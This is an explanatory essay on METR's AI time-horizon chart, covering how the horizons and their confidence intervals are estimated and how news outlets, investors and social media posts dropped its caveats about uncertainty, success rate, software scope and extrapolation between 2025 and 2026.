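# How AI capability trend charts lose their uncertainty caveats in public, and what can be done about it

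## What a capability trend chart shows and what its caveats say

A capability trend chart plots some measure of what AI systems can do against time. Each dot usually represents one model, the horizontal axis shows its release date, and readers can easily extend the line through the dots into the future. The organisations that test AI models or forecast their progress publish these charts with a margin of error for each dot, a description of the tests, and a warning about how far the trend can be extrapolated. When other people repost the chart, put it in a headline or build an investment case on it, they often leave out these caveats. The harm this does depends on which caveat is missing and what claim the chart is used to support.

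The best-known of these charts comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023. It has a staff of 30, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 profile in The Indian Express. Its funding comes mainly from private philanthropy, and the AI companies whose models it helps to test give it computing credits but no money. METR first published the chart in March 2025, and within a year both AI researchers and Wall Street investors were studying it closely.

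The vertical axis shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of about four minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, which pools many tests into one score but has no units an outsider could interpret. Minutes and hours seem to need no explanation, which is a great strength in a chart but also makes it easy to misread.

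### From a stopwatch to a trend line

Most AI tests saturate within a few years, meaning that models come to solve nearly all the tasks and the scores no longer distinguish strong models. METR wanted a measure that would last, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed suite of 170 tasks that vary widely in length. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 take from about a minute to about thirty hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take an expert a full working day.

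METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it against the clock. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. David Rein, a co-author of the study, explained on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take far longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. If nobody succeeded at a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher or outside expert estimates the time. Nguyen and Fithian count estimated times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026.

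The AI model then attempts the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or fail, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating.

Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, a logistic curve, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. In a note of March 2026 METR set out the formula, which amounts to this:

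$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *p* is the predicted chance of success, and *h* and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate:

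$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% horizon the bracket equals one quarter.

METR calculates the margin of error with a hierarchical bootstrap. Its code builds a new task suite by drawing at random from the real one, first groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve, records the horizon, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. METR then plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this axis means exponential growth, and its slope gives the horizon's doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for the leading models of 2019 to 2025.

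As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential pattern comes from the data rather than the method.

### One model worked through

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Putting those two figures into the second formula gives a β of about 0.58. The fitted curve then gives the model a 71% chance of success on a task that takes a human one hour and a 43% chance on one that takes eight hours. Because the curve slopes gently, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly eleven.

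The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11.2 times the lower, or about 3.5 doublings, which is roughly two years of progress at seven months per doubling. If the true value were at the lower bound, the model would be about ten months of progress weaker than its dot indicates, and at the upper bound it would be nearly fifteen months stronger. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, wrote in a January 2026 METR note that he really had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

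A point estimate, the single best-guess number without its interval, leaves all of this out. "Claude can do five-hour tasks" also leaves out how successes are spread across tasks. A 50% success rate rarely means an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that hosts the chart, reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

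### Sampling error

The interval shows only how much the horizon might have moved if METR had picked other tasks of the same general sort. METR regards this choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in each direction.

In January 2026 METR partly tested its error bars by expanding its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimating 14 models. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose only from 289 to 320 minutes. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell 57% to 3.6 minutes, just below the bottom of its old interval. As METR reported, the new estimates generally lay within the old intervals. But someone who had kept only the point estimates could not have known that a 55% revision was unremarkable.

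The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 170 and 729 minutes, about 2.1 doublings. The interval was wider again for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this model had a point estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To pin down a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. When a model passes nearly everything, only a few hard tasks hold down the right-hand side of the curve, and an imitation suite that happens to miss them will produce a very long horizon. Lee also quotes Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

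By then METR was conceding in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. In May it added a notice to the chart page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These include tasks far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

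Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both models face the same tasks and an unusually hard sample tends to lower both results. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Modelling choices

Different reasonable analyses of the same test results can give different horizons. METR's March 2026 note is mostly about this, though it was prompted by a mistake in the fitting code. The code contained a regularisation term, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. When METR removed the term on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent models dropped by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

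The note goes on to try out other choices. These are its estimates for the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Another plausible curve in place of the logistic | Down by up to 35% |
| Private tasks only, in case models had seen the public ones | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6; mostly within 5–10% for other models |
| Correction for noise in the human task times | Down by about 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
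| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% |

The shape of the fitted curve affects the 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail trivial ones. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

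The note estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. When task times are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which makes the strongest models look more capable than they are.

Most of these adjustments lower the estimate. They are alternatives, so their percentages can't be added together. METR thinks reasonable choices generally leave the result inside the published interval, but that reassures only readers who have the interval. Someone who sees just "12 hours" can't tell that the likeliest corrections would make the number smaller.

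The 80% horizon is even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that METR's 80% figures were too high by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at under one minute, compared with METR's estimate of about 15. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR replied that METR's curve already accounts for much of this variation because it is fitted to both easy and hard tasks at each length. The post's author withdrew the description of METR's method but not the concern. The statistician's own model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Since competent people's estimates differ by a factor of roughly twenty, the 80% figure looks like a poor candidate for the "conservative"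 number in a headline.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem with the axis. They estimated how hard each task is for AI models and compared that with how long the task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two look identical on the chart.

### Coverage

An error bar describes uncertainty about the tasks in the suite and others like them. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other domains can be very different. According to Kwa's note, METR's follow-up work found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

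The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes them so unrealistic that they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, though he credits METR with listing the differences openly. He is harsher about the people who supplied the human times, a small and, in his view, biased sample. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models were improving at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which Witkin's verdict doesn't fully account for.

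Naam disputes even this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which horizons on real work are far shorter than on METR's suite. In the same data, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. A few months at one company is a short period compared with six years of data, but OpenAI's figures cover the work that people want to know about. METR's own November 2026 update also points to a gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

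The task lengths on the chart also depend on who is timed. The people METR times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. When METR tried models on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" on the chart may take twenty minutes for someone who does that work regularly.

Time horizons are usually measured at a 50% success rate. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at 98% or better, and that METR cannot measure a 99% horizon without something like 300 varied tasks at every length. For AI models, the 50% horizon is, in Kwa's words, "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate." It is not the time a model can work unattended, since models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than a human would.

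### Extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a one-month horizon, which they count as 167 working hours, and estimated that AI would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. They said this depends on the results generalising to real software work, and warned that the growth rate might change.

The LessWrong reanalysis fitted four curves, each assuming a different shape of growth, to METR's data from the enlarged suite. All four matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The dates below are averages, with 95% ranges in brackets. The 125-year horizon is a threshold used in forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a group that tries to predict when AI will automate coding.

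| Assumed growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Faster than exponential, quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Faster than exponential, power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
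| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Each range in the table is valid only if its curve is the right one, and the same is true of the shaded band around a fitted trend line. This is why a band can look narrow in 2030 even though a different curve could move the date by years or give no date at all.

METR's reply, on its chart page, is that an exponential fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight-line or hyperbolic trend, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Kwa also commented under the reanalysis that some of the rival curves would probably fit the earliest models badly. The author then added those models, and the four curves still came out close together. The data so far seem to rule out some curves but leave more than one possible.

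Kwa is, if anything, more sceptical than his critics about very long horizons. In his note, he observes that changing only the setting for how sharply growth accelerates in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can shift the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. He also doubts that "a three-year horizon" has a settled meaning, because projects of that length involve other people and METR's suite had no tasks that involved interacting with a human. The suite Nguyen and Fithian analysed stops at around 30 hours, and they warn that difficulty might not stay roughly proportional to the logarithm of the time humans take on longer tasks.

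### Why the slope is firmer than the dots

If METR had every horizon wrong by the same factor, say because its testers were all too slow, the whole line would move up or down on a logarithmic axis, but its slope would stay the same. This is the reasoning behind a remark in the original chart's caption that the forecast of AI agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade would hold even if the measurements were "off by a factor of 10". A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at the seven-month rate. That is a short delay for someone asking whether agents will do such work in the next decade, though it is a long one for an investor.

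Errors that affect single models also matter less, because the trend line covers such a wide range. Kwa remarks that GPT-2's horizon in 2019 might have been half a second or three seconds, and that it hardly matters which. A rough calculation with two points supports this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years later, has a horizon of 50 minutes. Getting there from half a second takes about 12.6 doublings, or 5.7 months each, and getting there from three seconds takes about 10, or 7.2 months each. The sixfold uncertainty about GPT-2 changes the doubling time by a month and a half, and it would change the actual fit less, because that uses many more models.

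*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this more thoroughly by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much more sensitive. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. There was no data to test whether METR's better testers tended to get the harder tasks, which could make the slope itself wrong.

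The trend is less certain over shorter periods, though. When METR enlarged its task suite, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although that comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89, largely because METR had changed the mix of tasks. The recent slope also depends on the long tasks, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the rest. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025.

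Some claims based on the chart need its caveats more than others. "The length of software tasks that AI can do has doubled every six or seven months for years" is sound enough without error bars, as long as the word "software" stays in. "This model can do twelve hours of work" is misleading without the interval, the success rate and the kind of task. A forecast of when AI will be able to do month-long projects needs to state its assumption about the shape of growth. Perhaps the most fragile claim is that progress has just sped up, which is tempting whenever a model sets a record. Opus 4.6 landed well above the earlier trend line, at twice the horizon of the previous leader, but Lee pointed out that with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

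## The METR time horizon chart in circulation, 2025 to 2026

People who saw the chart in a social media screenshot or a newsletter paragraph usually had no way to make these distinctions. METR updated the chart many times between March 2025 and November 2026, and five releases got most of the attention: the launch, the results for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the enlarged set of tests released on 20 November 2026. Four caveats applied throughout: the horizons had wide uncertainty intervals, assumed a 50% success rate, came from software and related technical work, and measured hours of human labour rather than machine running time. People who passed the chart on to new audiences rarely dropped all four caveats at once, and some of the problems began with METR's own publicity.

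### The launch, March 2025

METR launched the chart on 19 March 2025 with a paper, a blog post and a thread on X. The thread opened by announcing a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents". METR wrote that the length of tasks AIs can do was doubling about every seven months. In that sentence, METR did not give a success rate, mention software or explain that "length" meant how long the tasks take humans. It was more careful in the blog post. In the caption to the main chart, it gave the 50% success rate, explained that task lengths were based on how long human professionals took, and identified the shaded band as a 95% confidence interval. Its forecast for the coming decade was about software tasks.

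In their essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis blame METR for much of what came next. They say the paper was written responsibly for the most part, but complain that METR's blog and tweets "dropped the careful qualifications" and claimed far more than the study supported. They wonder whether publicists or a chatbot wrote them. The criticism is fair to the opening post on X but mostly unfair to the blog post, which kept all four caveats in some form, though it said much less than the paper about how METR's tasks differ from real jobs.

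A footnote in the same essay may be the better evidence. In it, Marcus and Davis point out that the famous version of the chart isn't in the paper. METR labeled that version's vertical axis with everyday tasks, placing answering a question at 15 seconds, counting the words in a passage at two minutes, and finding a fact on the web at eleven minutes. Marcus and Davis assume that these are average times for particular items in the test suite, but a reader who doesn't know the paper would more naturally take them for a scale of human activity in general, on which AI is steadily climbing. METR's own version therefore made it easy to overlook that the chart is about software tasks.

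Marcus and Davis also think the axis is meaningless. They argue that GPT-4's horizon could be 30 seconds on one reasonable collection of word-counting and question-answering tasks and 20 minutes on another, a fortyfold difference. When METR enlarged its suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, a large change but far smaller than fortyfold. However, both suites came from METR and covered the same kinds of work, so the comparison can't show what would have happened with songwriting, another of Marcus and Davis's examples.

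Some people who shared the chart claimed more than METR had. Marcus and Davis quote a tweet predicting that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest cognitive tasks" that take over an hour. Messiness is a term from METR's paper, so whoever wrote the tweet had probably read some of it. But Witkin notes that no model in the paper had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. The tweet also extended a result about software to cognitive tasks in general. Marcus and Davis report that none of the tweets they saw considered that the result might not apply outside software.

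In Witkin's account, researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposted screenshots of the chart on X for months, usually to suggest that AI would soon replace much of the world's office work. Publications covering AI regularly cited it, including Transformer, which ran his essay. He quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." Those people had no earlier, more cautious version to compare it with.

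Witkin thinks METR should have led with the results for the messier tasks, and that its work would then have had far less impact. He is probably right about the impact. But the paper found a similar rate of improvement on messy and clean tasks, so the chart would have shown lower levels with a similar slope. His other complaint concerns a hard-to-find caveat about the human times. METR set these times for its 97 main software tasks from 286 successful attempts, about three per task, mostly by people recruited through its employees' professional contacts. People who shared the chart can hardly be blamed for leaving out a caveat that, in Witkin's view, METR had been less than upfront about.

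While some people who used the chart in 2025 made it more dramatic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used it that August to lower his expectations, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen decent arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but the models hadn't come close. The doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, which he read as somewhat faster progress on software engineering tasks but not a large jump.

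Two months later Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, introduced an update to an international safety report for policymakers. They wrote that the length of software engineering and related research tasks that the best systems could complete with 50% reliability had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. They had already explained that task length meant the time a human would take. Of the four caveats, they left out only the interval. The other three fitted into a couple of sentences, even in an article whose headline was about how fast AI was moving, so lack of space is a weak excuse for omitting them.

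### Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025

When METR announced its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on X, it gave both the point estimate and the whole interval, from under two hours to over twenty. MIT Technology Review pointed this out in a February 2026 article that called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. The article also described reactions at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, where one safety researcher announced that he would change the direction of his research and another employee posted "mom come pick me up i'm scared".

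Neither of them got a fact wrong. A joke doesn't need a confidence interval, and a researcher may sensibly change plans because of an uncertain result. But reactions like these spread without the number they refer to or the range around it, and these came from people whom outsiders would expect to be well informed. In this case, METR had already published the interval on the same website where the reactions left it out.

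The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* shows that better coverage took little effort. The headline limits the claim to "some tasks." In two short paragraphs, the German news site gave the 50% success rate and the drop to 27 minutes at 80%, which it noted was about the same as for older models. It also reported METR's view that the upper limit of over 20 hours was probably noise from limited test data. It left out the lower limit, so readers did not learn that the true figure might be under two hours.

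The Decoder then added its own caveat but got it wrong, reporting that the test covered only 14 samples when the suite had 170 tasks. Fourteen appears to be the number of tasks in one range of lengths. Having so few tasks in that range was a real weakness, but omitting the range made the whole test sound too small to take seriously.

On the forum LessWrong, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* criticized readers who had sharply revised their expectations because of this one result. It argued that if Opus 4.5 really was as far ahead as its 50% horizon implied, other tests that track general ability should have shown a similar lead, and they didn't. A month later METR (2026) re-estimated the model's horizon on the enlarged suite and got a slightly higher figure, which makes it less likely that an unusual sample of tasks had produced the first one. The new estimate doesn't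 explain why the other tests disagreed, and a reader who saw only the METR chart would not have known that they did.

Investors also cited METR's trend. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published a post called "2026: This is AGI", in which two of its partners argued that agents able to work through long tasks already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. They extrapolated from METR's seven-month doubling time and wrote that agents should be able to work reliably by 2028 on tasks that take human experts a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century.

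Sequoia's sentence mentions "human experts", so it keeps the point that task length is measured by how long people take. Its forecast may also account for the success rate more than it appears to. With a seven-month doubling time, the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would reach an eight-hour day by about the middle of 2026, not 2028. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes would need about four doublings, or 29 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. If the partners started from the 80% horizon, they used the more cautious of METR's two series, but 80% is still a generous reading of "reliably".

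However, Sequoia leaves out the confidence interval and the restriction to software, and it sets no limit on extrapolation. A century of working time is roughly 200,000 hours, while METR's longest tasks took about 30. Sequoia's last forecast therefore names a specific year for a task length nearly thirteen doublings beyond anything METR had tested. The phrase "If we trace out the exponential" is a condition of sorts, but most readers won't take it as a warning that the curve might not be exponential.

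### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

By the time METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, two versions of the chart were in circulation. METR had re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on the original version, because some were no longer publicly available, some needed different software to run, and some had never been near the frontier. GPT-5's time horizon was more than an hour longer in screenshots taken after the end of January than in earlier ones. Comparing figures from different versions could therefore overstate or understate progress.

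METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and called the measurement extremely noisy. David Rein repeated the warning with "we really mean it." Within two weeks, METR corrected its fitting code, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The change was tiny compared with the width of the uncertainty interval, but anyone who had written "14.5 hours" in a presentation now had the wrong number.

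Lee kept the interval, which he found by hovering over the dot for Opus 4.6 on METR's page. The most important figures were available to anyone who did the same, but a screenshot taken without hovering would omit them. Lee says the chart, and this dot in particular, did much to create the impression that AI progress had sped up.

General news outlets had more trouble describing the chart accurately. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), published on a British local radio station's website on 25 February, correctly said that the chart assessed software development. But it then said that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, and that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked".

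METR measured the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. When that length doubles, the model isn't twice as good at any given task. For example, if Opus 4.5's horizon doubled and the curve worked through earlier kept its slope, its predicted success would rise from 43% to 53% on an eight-hour task and from 71% to 79% on a one-hour task. "Twice as good" overstates these solid improvements, and it omits both the human time and the success rate, so readers couldn't tell what had doubled.

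METR's estimates were getting less reliable as its suite neared saturation. The same item's headline, "AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure", reports this correctly but presents it as proof of speed. Readers come away more impressed by the number, even though they have just been given a reason to trust it less. METR also links the two ideas, with good reason, since models outgrew the suite by improving. But a saturated suite can show only that models are very capable, not how capable, and people were using METR's suite to compare a doubling time of seven months with one of four.

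By April, The Indian Express was reporting that AI companies had fought to outdo one another's time horizons and had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in hopes of keeping the line going up. The newspaper added that it might be "only a slight exaggeration" to claim, as some had, that the chart was holding up the global stock market. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani told the paper that METR's evaluations had "escaped containment" from the Silicon Valley AI community.

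Bommasani's point is easy to believe, and the Sequoia post is an example of it. The stock market claim is much harder to establish. Investors in early 2026 also had revenue figures, chip order books and their own experience of the products, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of one chart. Even if the chart did influence investors, it doesn't show what customers will pay for. To forecast earnings from a time horizon, a trader would need to know at least the success rate and the kind of task.

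### Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026

METR reported a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview instead of its usual point estimate. It gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", the point at which it considered its measurements to become unreliable. On a chart, a dot at 16 hours looks the same as any other dot, even though the task suite could not measure how much higher the true value was.

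"AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it", an article in the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, described what happened next as a classic weekend brouhaha on X, with one excited poster suggesting that AI was "taking off". The article reported that the model had completed some tasks that would take skilled humans roughly 16 hours, and that METR considered measurements at that level noisy. It kept those qualifications but left out the 50% success rate, at least in its opening account. That omission matters because the article went on to discuss whether companies would trust such a system with their work, and a manager deciding that would want to know that the headline horizon is the task length at which half the attempts fail.

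In the same month, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, a newsletter for private investors, dropped nearly all of the caveats from METR's chart. It introduced the chart with the question of how long an AI can keep working before it starts making mistakes. It described this ability as AI's "growing attention span" and told subscribers that some systems could now stay on track for nearly an hour.

This treats the time horizon as how long a model works before it errs, when METR's figure is how long the tasks take humans. It also omits the success rate. At a 50% horizon, a model is by definition as likely to fail as to succeed, so "before it starts making mistakes" is close to the opposite of what METR measured. Banyan Hill did list software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, but as examples of "real-world tasks", a description that METR's critics dispute.

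The newsletter's number was also more than a year out of date. "Nearly an hour" was right for the best model at the chart's launch, but by May 2026 METR's figure was at least sixteen times higher. The article therefore exaggerated what a time horizon means and greatly understated how long the horizons had become. These mistakes don't cancel out, and the newsletter could still promise its readers a dramatic future in which an hour becomes a day, then a week, then the work of whole teams over several years. It didn't mention that the seven-month doubling time might change.

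### The enlarged suite, November 2026

In METR's release of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues offered evidence about the abilities of public models that are relevant to speeding up AI research and development. Most of the reporting on it covered a broader subject. Their title mentions both the rapid improvement and the growing difficulty of measuring it, which is about as much as anyone can do to keep a finding and its main limitation together.

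MIT Technology Review covered the release the same day, and the website Newsroom America summarised that coverage twice. The first summary, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), credits nearly every statement to the magazine. The second is an overview compiled from two such summaries, so its readers were at least three steps from METR. Two details show what can happen over those steps.

One error is in the doubling time. The first summary cites MIT Technology Review for the claim that METR's original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months. The Newsroom America overview drops the attribution and states the four months as fact. The original figure was seven months. Four months is close to what METR found in January 2026 for models released since 2023, so somebody seems to have attached the later rate to the earlier chart, either at the magazine or when summarising it. This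 hides the most newsworthy change in the trend since 2025, that it got steeper, so a reader would conclude that AI was keeping to its old pace.

In another experiment, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged them. Both summaries report that none of the designs was considered useful, and the overview uses this result as its one-line description of the experiment. Further down, the overview adds that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

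Both statements may be true, if a design can barely pass and still be of no practical use to the people who asked for it. But "not one useful" suggests that models lack the skill, while the two grades describe a skill that went from poor to marginal in a year. The short version left out that improvement, which this time made AI look weaker than METR had found it. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and his caution applies both to the reported improvement and to the claim that models lack the skill.

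Coverage of the release also drew on OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight. Success ranged by type of task from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Each of these numbers comes with a success rate, a task length and a type of work, so it is much harder to misquote than a single time horizon.

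Applying METR's formula to these figures, with each band represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a very rough comparison. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks comes out at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. Both are far below the sixteen hours or more that METR had measured on its own suite in May, but the increase corresponds to a doubling time of about five months. On the same assumptions, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, but these two values are little better than guesses because they lie well outside the two bands.

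The difference between the 50% and 80% horizons helps to explain how people could look at the same company's data and disagree. Naam emphasised the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon when he argued that the influential charts were wrong. Someone who preferred the 50% horizon could have used data from the same months to argue that the trend was holding up well on real work. Because the choice of success rate favours one side, a writer who doesn't state it takes that side without telling the reader.

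The title of Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also leaves out qualifications that appear in the text. Naam acknowledges that METR's chart measures benchmark performance, credits METR with working on the gap between benchmarks and real jobs, and directs most of his criticism at people who extend the trend line. None of this implies that the chart is wrong about benchmark performance.

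Within days of the release, the writer Richard Hanania used Naam's argument in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic. The critic had written that METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench all showed rapid exponential growth, and that extrapolating them "suggests very short timelines". The critic left out two caveats, the restriction to software and the dependence on an assumed shape of growth. The list also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because seven problems from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, were in the original time horizon suite.

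### Growth faster than the original trend

People who shared the chart without its caveats can reasonably reply that progress has mostly been faster than the trend it showed. A careful reader in March 2025 would have warned against assuming that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, but they went on to double faster than that.

A simple projection illustrates the gap by starting from a one-hour horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, slightly above METR's original estimate of 50 minutes, and doubling the horizon every seven months.

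| Model | Projected horizon | METR's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.3 hours | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (measured by May 2026) | 4.4 hours | at least 16 hours | not reliable |

For Opus 4.5, the projection falls just outside the interval from the enlarged suite but inside the wider one METR published in December. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval is above the old trend. Some of the modelling choices METR later tried would lower its estimates by about a third, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The projection also treats the starting point as exact, and record-setting models are the most likely to have had a lucky draw of tasks. Even so, anyone who quoted the seven-month trend in 2025 without error bars would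 have led their audience to expect less than METR later measured.

This is a good defence against one charge, that dropping the interval or the warning about extrapolation always leads to hype. Sequoia's projection, which stated no uncertainty, was already too slow within weeks of its publication. On the reading suggested above, its line would have put the 80% horizon at about 36 minutes in February 2026, while METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes.

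The other two caveats still apply despite this defence. However fast the growth on METR's suite, the hours measure how long tasks take humans, not how long models run, and the result covers only software. The tweet that Marcus and Davis mocked predicted that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks of over an hour. In October 2026, long after that deadline, OpenAI's agents were completing just under half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, in a field where models are unusually strong. The tweet didn't specify what counts as a reasonable job or which tasks belong in the sample, so the prediction could be judged nearly right or badly wrong.

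## AI forecasts, surveys and studies that lost their caveats

Like METR's chart, AI forecasts, a survey and a randomised trial reached the public without their caveats. Sceptics dropped some of these caveats, and people alarmed by AI dropped others.

### AI 2027

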